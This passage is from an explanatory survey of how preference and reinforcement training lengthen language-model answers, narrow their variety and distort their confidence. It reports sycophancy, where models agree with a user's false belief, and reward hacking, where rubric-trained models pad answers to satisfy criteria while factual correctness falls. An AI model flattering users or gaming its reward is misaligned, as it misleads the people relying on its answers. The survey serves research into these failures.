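With the usual β of 0.01 to 0.1, 1/β is between 10 and 100, and linear extrapolation predicts an increase of 300 to 3,000 tokens. The extrapolation is unreliable that far out because the covariance between reward and length among the policy's current answers can change during training. It can shrink once the policy produces mostly a few kinds of high-scoring answer, or grow if training moves the policy toward answers where the reward depends more on length.

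Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove the same result for any bounded feature and apply it to agreement with a user's false belief. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here.) For a feature that an answer either has or lacks, they show that the change is also proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of the reference model's answers that have it. Other things being equal, the change is therefore largest when half the answers have the feature and close to zero when nearly all or almost none do. They also warn that under strong optimisation, a few rare answers with extremely high scores can outweigh the average and even reverse the direction of the change, because the weights are exponential.

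To test the prediction, they took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with public reward models. On 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. They then had a chat model write N replies per prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As N grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where agreeing replies had scored higher and less common on the others. This confirms the direction of the change but not its size, and picking the best of N replies is simpler than reinforcement learning.

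### The first experiments on length

Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way To Go*, measured each step of this process. They trained a reward model on each of three preference datasets, then used PPO to optimise LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, against each reward model. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to general questions. Stack contains technical questions from Stack Exchange, with answers ranked by upvotes. In RLCD, a set of dialogues, a language model wrote both of the answers being compared and was instructed to make one of them worse.

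| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer is the preferred one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that remains at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The last row comes from sorting answers into bins 20 tokens wide and comparing rewards before and after PPO within each bin. On WebGPT, rewards barely rose within bins, so almost all of the model's gain came from writing longer answers.

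WebGPT has the weakest preference for length in its data but the strongest correlation between length and score in its reward model. Singhal and colleagues followed individual pairs of answers through the reward model's training and found that it made little progress on most of them. The longer answer was the preferred one in the overwhelming majority of pairs that the model ranked correctly with high confidence, while the shorter was preferred in most of those it got confidently wrong. After training, the WebGPT reward model chose the preferred answer only 61.5% of the time. If a reward model learns little else, length can dominate its scores even when the longer answer is preferred only 56% of the time.

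The imbalance in the data seems to be a cause of the long answers. When pairs were removed from Stack until longer and shorter answers won equally often, PPO produced answers of 148 tokens, shorter than the starting model's.

They then dropped the reward model altogether and trained on length alone. The reward was

R(y) = 1 − |length(y)/N − 1|

which is highest when an answer has exactly N tokens, with N set to 156, 200 and 120 for WebGPT, Stack and RLCD. A panel of language models that imitates human annotators compared the results on 500 prompts per dataset. The length-trained models beat the starting model in 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons. Ordinary PPO with a learned reward model had managed 58%, 58% and 63%.

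So a reward with no information about content reproduced nearly all of the measured improvement. A preference for long answers among the judges cannot be the whole explanation. When Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest, the answers on WebGPT and RLCD were longer than those of the length-trained models but won only 48% and 52% of the time. Training towards a moderate length, with a KL penalty, apparently also improved the answers in some other way. Singhal and colleagues note that answers of the right length are often more informative, and that their results may not carry over to larger models with better preference data.

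### Growth beyond the gap in the data

DPO lengthens answers too, even without a separate reward model. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's HH dialogues and on Reddit summaries. In HH, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, a gap of about a twentieth of a standard deviation. For the summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. The DPO models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data, and a smaller β made the answers longer, as the covariance rule predicts for a feature that correlates with reward. On HH, most of the growth came within the first tenth of a pass through the data.

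Park and colleagues examined DPO's implicit reward, β · log(π/π_ref), to find out where the extra length came from. The reward was almost unrelated to length on answers from the preference data, but length explained 30 to 46% of its variance on answers that the trained policy wrote. They conclude that the policy exploits its implicit reward outside the range of the data, much as an RLHF policy exploits a reward model.

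Part of that correlation comes from how the implicit reward is calculated, though. The reward is a sum over tokens, and on text the policy generates, the average term can't be negative because it is a KL divergence. Longer answers therefore tend to get a higher implicit reward even if the policy has learned nothing about length. The doubling in answer length is the firmer result, and it shows that the average length gap in a preference dataset is a poor predictor of how long a model's answers will become.

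### Where the link between length and reward fades

The covariance rule also implies that growth should slow wherever extra length stops adding reward. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) looked for that point. They trained reward models on the HH data, starting from Alibaba's 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, then fitted a small network to predict the reward from token count alone. Below 100 tokens, the reward rose in nearly a straight line with length. Between 100 and 200, it rose more slowly and unevenly. Above 200, they could no longer distinguish the relation from noise.

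The bias still caused errors within that range. The larger reward model matched the human choice in 80% of pairs where people preferred the longer answer, but only 59% where they preferred the shorter one.

A policy trained against such a reward model would gain a lot of reward by going from 50 tokens to 100, but little by going from 250 to 300. These thresholds probably depend on the data. Answers in HH average fewer than 80 tokens, so the reward models had few long ones to learn from. Newer reward models still mildly favour longer answers on varied questions.

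Two hundred tokens is about 150 English words, and many current assistants write far more. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested how models respond to a stored note that the user likes short answers. Without the note, the median answer was 530 words for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 258 for GLM-5.3 Flash and 162 for GPT-6 Luna. A reward shaped like the one Zhao and colleagues measured would not push a model to 530 words, so other pressures must be lengthening some of these models' answers.

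### Rubrics that reward content

One candidate is a newer kind of reward that involves no comparison between answers. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, each prompt comes with a list of criteria, for instance that the answer names at least three symptoms or advises seeing a doctor. A language model, the verifier, decides which criteria an answer meets. If criterion k has weight w_k, and g_k is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

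R = Σ w_k · g_k / Σ w_k

Training can make answers longer even if no one in the process likes long answers. Meeting another criterion usually takes another sentence, and an extra sentence that meets none doesn't lower the score.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way on medical and scientific questions. They sorted about 13,000 criteria by what they check. Criteria that reward the presence of something, whether a fact, a disclaimer or a point of style, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. The imbalance is understandable, since it is easier to list what a good answer should contain than all the ways it could go wrong.

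During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The share of presence criteria the model met, by weight, rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of criteria against errors it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. For a given prompt, checkpoints that met more presence criteria also wrote longer answers (a correlation of 0.53), but there was no such correlation for the criteria against errors. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train with reweighted rubrics to test whether the link between presence criteria and length is causal. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions with physician-written criteria, the same model's answers also grew, from 2,067 to 3,444 characters.

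The judges usually preferred the longer answers when they had the rubric and the shorter ones when they didn't. In the medical run with a strong verifier, a panel of three leading models from 2025 and 2026 graded by the rubric and preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

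The drop in factual correctness could reflect longer answers rather than less reliable claims, because the instructions told the judges to count false claims. The separate claim counts roughly fit this explanation, since answers that met more presence criteria had more incorrect claims but not a higher error rate. The distinction may not matter much to a reader who acts on one of the false claims.

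### Are the longer answers simply better?

Someone could accept everything so far and still argue that length is a by-product of quality. A thorough answer takes more words than a vague one, so a good reward model should score longer answers higher on average, and a model that learns to be thorough will write more.

The covariance rule helps to state what is at issue. Split the reward into r = q + e, where q is the real worth of an answer to the user and e is the reward model's error. The covariance splits in the same way:

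Cov(length, r) = Cov(length, q) + Cov(length, e)

In the earlier example, the first part might contribute 25 of the 30 tokens and the second part 5, or the reverse. Training lengthens the answers at the same rate in either case, so neither the growth nor the overall correlation can show which split is correct.

There is good evidence that people have some preference for length. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed PRISM, a dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people rated up to four models' answers to the same prompt. Length was among the features linked to higher ratings. In written comments, some participants asked for longer or more detailed answers and others for shorter ones. Those who asked for shorter answers also gave length less weight in their ratings, even when they had made the request in an earlier conversation, so the preference seems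 to be real and to differ between people. However, the median answer in PRISM had only 57 words, so a preference for longer answers in this dataset doesn't imply a preference for 500-word ones. A reward model that extends the trend from short answers to long ones could wrongly favour them.

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) tried to isolate the useful part of the preference for length, using language models as judges. It divides quality into desirability, which includes traits such as correctness and doesn't depend on length, and the amount of information, which does. Answers written with an instruction to be detailed beat answers written with no such instruction, which in turn beat answers written with an instruction to be concise. This partly supports the defense of longer answers, but the result concerns what judges reward, and they may reward information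 the user doesn't need.

Close agreement between judges would not settle the matter either. In *JudgmentBench*, a study of how practising lawyers assess model-written legal documents, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn that raters who agree may all be relying on surface cues only loosely connected to quality.

*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared preferences between clinical answers with scores on specific safety criteria. The preferred answers were systematically longer, but they tended to score worse on the criteria that matter most for safety. In this study, at least, safety does not explain why raters preferred longer answers.

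Another way to separate content from padding is to make a model write less and see what it leaves out. *Remembered as Brief* did this by listing, for each scenario, the critical items the user needed for a decision and the optional ones. The table gives the share of items that each model included without and with the note about short answers.

| Model | Median words | Critical items included | Optional items included |
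|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 478 → 84 | 88% → 70% | 45% → 23% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 530 → 152 | 96% → 89% | 61% → 37% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 258 → 144 | 94% → 87% | 57% → 41% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 162 → 108 | 97% → 94% | 47% → 40% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro used 71% fewer words and still included more than nine-tenths of the critical items it had included before, along with three-fifths of the optional ones. Most of the words it dropped can't have been needed to convey either kind of item. But every model also lost some critical items, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which made the deepest cut, lost the most. The objection is partly right, because some of the length carries content that users need. In the wordiest models, though, a larger part does not, and a reward that merely correlates with length encourages both.

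### Long reasoning has other causes

Reasoning models can also write thousands of tokens of working before they answer, even when the reply is one sentence. Many products hide or collapse this working. The working grows mainly under RLVR, so neither raters' tastes nor a reward model's biases can explain it. Some of the growth is legitimate, because longer working sometimes helps a model reach the right answer, but some comes from how the training algorithm averages its loss.

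GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm for RLVR, samples a group of answers to each prompt and gives each one an advantage A, which is positive if the answer did better than the group's average and negative if it did worse. The original version divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens. Suppose two wrong answers have A = −1, but one is 100 tokens long and the other is 1,000. Each token of the short answer receives a push of −0.01, and each token of the long one only −0.001. Training therefore discourages each token of a long wrong answer less than each token of a short one. For right answers the push is positive, so training encourages each token of a short answer more.

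The same division can therefore make answers shorter or longer. *Tricks or Traps?* (2025) warns that it may bias a model towards brevity, because short correct answers get larger updates. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that a model that learned from both right and wrong answers wrote longer outputs than one that learned only from right ones, and that the extra length came disproportionately from wrong answers. The paper disputes others' claims that such growth is a sign of a model learning to reason. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), high accuracy leads to shorter answers and low accuracy to longer ones.

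*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) shows that Qwen3-1.7B-Base's incorrect answers became longer than its correct ones under GRPO's averaging. If that holds among answers to the same prompt, length has a negative covariance with a reward for correctness, and exact optimisation would shorten the answers. If they grew anyway, the cause would have to be the algorithm or the policy finding new, longer solutions that work.

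The practical effect of the averaging is less clear. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* finds it modest in GRPO, because right and wrong answers roughly balance each other within a step, and stronger in GSPO, a variant that works with the probability of whole answers. DAPO, another variant, divides the group's total loss by its total number of tokens, so each token counts equally. But *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) points out that the update then gives more weight to whichever set, right or wrong, has the longer answers.

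## Why preference training narrows the range of answers

The exponential weighting that lengthens answers also concentrates probability on the few answers with the highest scores. Researchers call this mode collapse. A mode is a peak in a probability distribution, and a collapsed model, which once had many peaks, puts nearly all its probability on one or two. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, an early post on the subject, describes "drastic biases toward particular completions and patterns".

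The term covers three kinds of loss. The first is repeated wording. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked models for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, and two of Alibaba's Qwen models returned the same nine words. The second is repeated ideas. When Jiang and colleagues collected 50 metaphors about time from each of 25 models, most were differently worded versions of "time is a river", with a smaller group around "time is a weaver". The third is a uniform style across answers to unrelated requests, which *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on the writer Gwern's website, calls "ChatGPTese".

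A model can lose one kind of variety and keep another, so each kind needs its own measure. Counting distinct word sequences detects repeated wording, and comparing the meaning of answers detects repeated ideas. To detect a house style, researchers have to compare answers to different prompts.

### From a 60/40 split to 98/2

Two possible answers are enough to show the narrowing. Suppose a share p of raters prefers answer A to answer B. In the Bradley–Terry model, this share corresponds to a score difference of

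r(A) − r(B) = log(p / (1 − p))

The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds by exp((r(A) − r(B))/β). If the reference model is indifferent between the two answers, its odds are 1, and the policy's odds in favour of A are

π(A)/π(B) = (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

Training therefore raises the raters' odds to the power 1/β, a result that Slocum and colleagues prove for both RLHF and DPO. A 60/40 split among raters means odds of 1.5. At β = 1 the policy also splits 60/40, but at β = 0.1 its odds become 1.5^10, or about 58, a split of roughly 98/2. The table shows how often the optimal policy writes A.

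| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Whether this is a fault depends on why the raters disagree. If A is better and 40% of raters misjudged it, a policy that nearly always writes A has corrected their errors, much as a majority vote would. Slocum and colleagues accept this point and note that much of the disagreement in HH-RLHF is thought to be noise. But if the raters have different tastes, the policy has dropped an answer that 40% of them preferred. Even a slight preference between two synonyms can make the model stop using one of them.

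Developers also have a good reason to keep β small. Suppose 95% of raters prefer a helpful answer to a rude one, and the reference model writes both equally often. At β = 1, the trained model would still be rude 5% of the time. At β = 0.1, it would be rude about once in six trillion answers. But a small β suppresses answers that only a minority of raters prefer in the same way, because they also get lower scores.

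### Does the KL penalty protect variety?

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual KL-regularised objective often has a collapsed solution, even with unlimited compute and perfect optimisation. A better algorithm would only reach that solution more reliably. This challenges the view, held by many researchers, that the KL penalty safeguards against collapse by keeping the policy close to a more varied reference model.

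They describe two ways this happens. The first occurs when scores differ. With a β of 0.001, which they call common, an answer that scores 0.1 higher becomes more than 10^43 times as likely as another that was equally likely under the reference model. The second occurs when scores are equal, as they are for all correct answers under RLVR. The factor exp(r/β) is then the same for each answer, so the optimal policy keeps the reference model's ratio between them. If the reference model writes one correct solution a thousand times as often as another, so will the trained model, whatever the value of β.

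When both the scores and the reference probabilities differ, β decides which answer wins. In one of their simulations, a familiar answer has a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference model, while a rarer one has a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. The two are equally likely in the solution when

β = (1 − 0.75) / (5.95 − 4.05) ≈ 0.13

Above this value the policy favours the familiar answer, and below it the better-scoring one. Only near 0.13 does it write both often.

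A rival explanation is that the direction of the KL divergence causes the narrowing. Textbooks describe the standard penalty, the "reverse" divergence KL(π ‖ π_ref), as mode-seeking, while the "forward" version, KL(π_ref ‖ π), is said to cover every mode. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) takes this view of RLVR and recommends other divergences. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the textbook contrast comes from fitting a simple curve to a complicated distribution. A single bell curve can't match two peaks, so it must fit one or spread over both. A language model is flexible enough to match both peaks if the target has them, so the result depends on the shape of the target. In their analysis, either direction can produce a varied or collapsed solution.

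One experiment tested the equal-score case by training Qwen2.5-3B to output 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either answer. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one of the two numbers, usually 1, which the base model already favoured.

This collapse is more extreme than their formula implies. With equal rewards, the exact solution keeps the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so a moderate preference should not become a complete one, and no run should settle on 2. Part of the collapse must therefore come from the training process, unless the base model almost never wrote 2.

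Their remedy, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), changes the reward for every answer y that scores above a chosen threshold. It picks one good answer z as an anchor and sets

r̄(y) = r(z) + β · (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y))

MARA gives rarer good answers a larger bonus. In the formula for the optimal policy, the bonus contributes a factor of π_ref(z)/π_ref(y), which cancels the reference model's preference and leaves all good answers equally likely. With this change, many runs wrote 1 and 2 about equally often. The results on open-ended chat were weaker. A small Qwen model gave an average of 4.01 distinct kinds of answer before training, 3.88 to 3.96 after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 4.14 to 4.62 after MARA, with standard errors of about 0.25. MARA's answers were no more varied than those from the ordinary methods on a measure based on meaning.

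*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to prove that KL regularisation "prevents mode collapse". Because exp(r/β) is never zero, every answer that the reference model might write keeps some probability. This is correct, but it is also true of the rude answer that appears once in six trillion times. The two papers disagree mainly about what counts as collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues require every high-scoring answer to be likely, while the proof only guarantees that every answer the reference model might write remains possible.

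The penalty preserves more variety than having no penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, and treats the penalty as an opposing force that needs careful tuning. With β = 0 and a single best answer, the optimum puts all its probability on that answer, a risk that *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) also notes. Still with β = 0, if many answers are equally correct, any mixture of them earns the full reward, so the mixture depends on the training process rather than the objective. A large β preserves the reference model's variety, including its bad answers, but the small values usually used preserve little of it wherever scores differ.

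Slocum and colleagues trace the problem to the fact that one coefficient does two jobs. The penalty can be written as

−β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref)

where the entropy H(π) rewards variety and the cross-entropy H(π, π_ref) charges the policy for writing things the reference model finds unlikely. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the entropy its own weight α. With an indifferent reference model, the odds in the two-answer case become (p/(1−p))^(1/α), so α = 1 restores the 60/40 split however small β is. In practice they got the best results from a compromise, because quality fell when α was large. A later comparison in *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) found the method more varied than RLHF in most cases but unstable. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it gave the least varied answers of all the methods tested, and their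 quality was below the starting model's.

### Raters who like familiar text

Training leaves the balance between good answers unchanged if they get equal scores, but equally good answers may not. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose that raters favour the more conventional of two answers, which they call typicality bias. They draw on psychological research that has found people tend to like what they have met before and to judge easily read text as more truthful.

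To measure how typical an answer is, they use its log-probability under the base model, which also serves as the reference policy in their analysis. Leaving out noise, the reward is then

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y|x)

where r_true is the answer's actual usefulness and α is the strength of the bias (a different α from the one in Soft Preference Learning). Substituting this into the formula for the optimal policy gives

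π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(x, y)/β)

When answers are equally useful, only the first factor affects their relative probabilities. Any positive α raises the exponent above 1, which makes common answers even more common. If α equals β, the exponent is 2, and two answers that the base model wrote 80% and 20% of the time are written 94% and 6% of the time after training.

Their test used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate human ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers with the same prompt and the same correctness rating, and found that the more typical answer tended to be rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 when Llama 3.1 405B Base measured typicality and 0.65 ± 0.07 when another base model, GLM 4.5 Base, did.

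This dataset therefore provides good evidence of a preference for typical text, but the cause and strength of that preference are less certain. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and the more typical one may also be clearer. Zhang and colleagues also measured typicality per token, whereas the exponent in the formula applies to the whole answer's probability. For answers of 100 tokens, a weight of 0.57 on the per-token average is equivalent to 0.0057 on the total. Taken at face value, that gives an exponent of 1.06 at β = 0.1, where using 0.57 directly would give 6.7. At β = 0.01, the corrected exponent is 1.57. The bias could still determine the choice between close alternatives, but these estimates don't show that it is the main cause of collapse.

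Zhang and colleagues also suggest a remedy that needs no training. Instead of asking for a joke about coffee, the user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities. A collapsed model responds to the first request with its most typical joke. The most typical response to the second request is a varied set, which may come close to the range of jokes the model learned in pretraining. In creative writing, this raised a measure of variety in meaning to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its level under ordinary prompting. People also compared pairs of outputs on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

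| | One at a time | Several in a list | Several with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a list gave nearly all of the improvement. The probabilities mattered more for poems and stories.

The success of a prompt suggests that a collapsed model still has much of its old variety but doesn't use it by default. Prompting can't always recover that variety, however. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained models to favour one side in everyday decisions that turn on cultural values, such as personal autonomy against loyalty to a group. The models soon chose that side by default. With more training, they also became worse at taking the other side when told to, mostly because they could no longer recognise which answer matched the instruction.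 In the RLHF and DPO runs, a weaker KL penalty made this worse. Some further training on recognition alone restored much of the lost ability. The training signal was deliberately one-sided, so ordinary post-training probably does less damage.

### How similar the answers are

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) reported an early measurement of this narrowing. Models trained with RLHF handled unfamiliar inputs better than models that had only supervised fine-tuning, but their outputs were less varied. Variety fell both among answers to the same prompt and across different prompts, so the models had also converged somewhat on a similar style regardless of the prompt.

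Jiang and colleagues later measured repetition on 100 open-ended requests based on real chatbot conversations. They used an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers, and scored the similarity of each pair of answers, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. More random sampling reduced repetition only a little. At a temperature of 2, with a filter to keep the text coherent, 61% of pairs from the same model still scored above 0.8.

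Randomly paired answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues caution that this is only a guide to the scale, since any two answers to the same request share a topic. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) provides a fairer baseline, using pairs that share a topic but express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs score 0.70 to 0.72, so the lowest averages between models are about what different ideas would produce. Same-request pairs in the original data still exceed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so some repetition remains.

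Answers from different people also vary more than answers from models. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) covers 13 languages and reports an average similarity of 0.857 for repeated answers from one model, 0.750 for answers from different models and 0.657 for answers from different people. The fairest comparison is between the last two, and their gap of 0.09 is much smaller than the gap of 0.20 between one model and different people. The repetitiveness of a single model still matters because millions of people may ask the same one.

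Preference training, shared pretraining data, or training on each other's output could make finished chat models similar, so their similarity alone is not enough to identify the cause. Jiang and colleagues leave the question open.

### Which stage removes the variety

To find out when output diversity is lost, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared checkpoints from three versions of Olmo 3, an open model family. All three start from the same 7-billion-parameter base model. The Think version was fine-tuned on about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models. The Instruct version is the fine-tuned Think model trained further on data from a broader set of sources. Both then went through DPO and RLVR. The RL-Zero version skipped fine-tuning and DPO, and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

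They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7% | 93% |

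Supervised fine-tuning, which involves no preferences, caused the largest loss of variety in both full pipelines. DPO removed a lot more from Instruct but little from Think, which had little left by then. Tülu 3, which Zhang and colleagues tested on poems, followed a similar pattern to Instruct. Its variety score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO, so DPO removed 22% of the original variety, compared with 23% in Instruct. The close match is partly luck, since the measures and tasks differ. Neither a small β nor typicality bias in preference data can account for the earlier, larger loss from supervised fine-tuning.

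The results for reinforcement learning also count against a simple reading of the theory. Think's last stage had no KL penalty, yet variety rose slightly. RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's variety, but its creative writing was no better than the base model's, with a win rate of about 50%. On that task, Think and Instruct won more than 97% of the time but lost 63% of their variety.

The loss is mostly in ideas rather than wording. On average, the base model's 16 answers contained the equivalent of 3.4 distinct meanings, while the final models' answers contained 1.8. On the creative-writing task, Think's variety of word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so a user who judges by vocabulary could easily miss the loss.

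Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes, so Karouzos and colleagues also measured variety among correct answers only. In that measurement, 83% of the loss remained on IFEval, a test of following instructions, but only 38% remained on MBPP, a set of programming problems. Most of the narrowing on MBPP therefore came from writing fewer faulty programs.

### When agreement stops signalling accuracy

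Researchers often treat agreement among repeated samples as a sign of confidence, but sharpening can make the samples agree without making the model more accurate.

Suppose a model answers two groups of factual questions, and each question has two plausible answers. In the first group, the model gives its favoured answer 60% of the time, and that answer is right for 60% of the questions. In the second group, both figures are 80%. Agreement among samples is then a good guide to accuracy, because the favoured answer appears in about 10 of 16 samples in the first group and 13 in the second. If training raises the odds of the favoured answer to the tenth power, the model gives it 98% of the time in the first group and practically always in the second. The favoured answers haven't changed, so they are still right for 60% and 80% of the questions. But all 16 samples now match about 76% of the time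 in the first group and almost always in the second.

In principle, sharpening preserves the order, since 98% is still less than 99.9999%. Someone who could read the exact probabilities could tell the groups apart and correct for the sharpening. With 16 samples, most of that information is lost. Training that favours wrong answers could do further damage by changing which answer is most likely.

The evidence supports parts of this argument. Slocum and colleagues predict that a sharpened policy will be highly confident whether or not it is right. On standard multiple-choice tests, their less sharp models were less overconfident and better calibrated than ordinary preference-trained ones. They made these models less sharp by changing the training objective, so the result is evidence that sharpening affects confidence. However, they measured the probabilities the models assigned to answer options,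 not how often sampled answers agreed.

The Olmo 3 results suggest that agreement among sampled answers is still somewhat useful as a sign of correctness. After supervised fine-tuning, Think retained 36% of the base model's variety on GSM8K, where it was 92% accurate, and 54% on a harder geometry set, where it was 50% accurate. Answers were still more varied where the model was more often wrong. However, this compares two whole tasks, and the variety measured is in the meaning of the full text. A user who samples one question 16 times needs to know whether agreement separates right from wrong answers within a task, which neither experiment measured.

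## How each training stage changes a model's confidence

If post-training concentrates probability on a few answers without adding knowledge, a model's probabilities should stop matching its accuracy. The best-known early evidence is a pair of plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI recorded the probability GPT-4 gave to each option (A, B, C and D) on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, then grouped the options by probability and checked how often those in each group were right. The pretrained model's probabilities generally matched its accuracy, but the match was much worse after post-training.

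Lower accuracy can't be the reason, because the two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice questions in OpenAI's exams. But the plots only show the model before and after post-training, so they can't show which stage worsened calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. The stage-by-stage evidence therefore comes from open models, mostly with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

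### Why next-token training produces calibration

Developers don't ask a base model for calibrated probabilities. The calibration comes from the loss function. Take all the questions on which a model gives its favourite answer a probability of c, and suppose that this answer is right for a share a of them. If the other answers keep their relative proportions, the average loss depends on c through

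−a · log c − (1 − a) · log(1 − c)

The slope of this expression is −a/c + (1 − a)/(1 − c), which is zero only when c = a. A model that is 70% confident but right 60% of the time has a loss of 0.696 on this part. Lowering its confidence to 60% cuts the loss to 0.673, even though the model has learned nothing new about the questions.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, prove a general version of this. A model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment that raises or lowers the favourite answer's probability depending on the current confidence would reduce its loss. The rest of their argument is only partly proved. They assume that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the network to learn, and then ask when such an adjustment is easy to learn.

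A model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" a less likely answer, it has to change the probabilities of its first words, before its phrasing is set. It can do this only if it can already predict how likely it is to answer "Paris", but it doesn't have to predict whether that answer is right.

To test the theory, they sampled 50 replies to each question, grouped those that gave the same answer, and took the largest group's share of the replies as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 such experiments on models with half a billion to about 70 billion parameters, using two sets of maths problems and two of factual questions. Base models that answered in a single word or a sentence were nearly always well calibrated. This held even for models with fewer than a billion parameters, which get many questions wrong but also spread their replies over many answers.

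Good calibration makes some errors unavoidable in a base model. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) considers facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model is expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A base model that never erred would have to be badly calibrated. Losing some calibration could therefore be worthwhile if post-training reduced errors by teaching the model to say "I don't know".

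### Base models that reason are underconfident

The theory also predicts an exception when a model works through a maths problem step by step. The model usually can't predict its final answer before it starts, so the argument for calibration no longer applies. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were indeed miscalibrated in this setting, and that they were underconfident.

Suppose a model writes 50 solutions to a problem. Thirty reach the right number, and the other 20 make various mistakes and reach a range of wrong numbers. The most common answer is right, but the confidence is only 60%. If most problems are like this, accuracy is close to 100% and confidence is far below it. The same base models were calibrated on the same kinds of maths problem when they had to answer immediately, so the subject doesn't explain the gap.

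A further experiment supports the explanation. The researchers trained a small add-on for each of several Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from the question alone, the spread of answers the model would give. Where the add-on predicted the spread badly, the model also tended to be badly calibrated.

Chat models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on the easy problems of GSM8K and overconfident on a harder set, so post-training doesn't make a model overconfident on everything. A model has little room to be overconfident when nearly all its answers are right.

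### From base model to DPO

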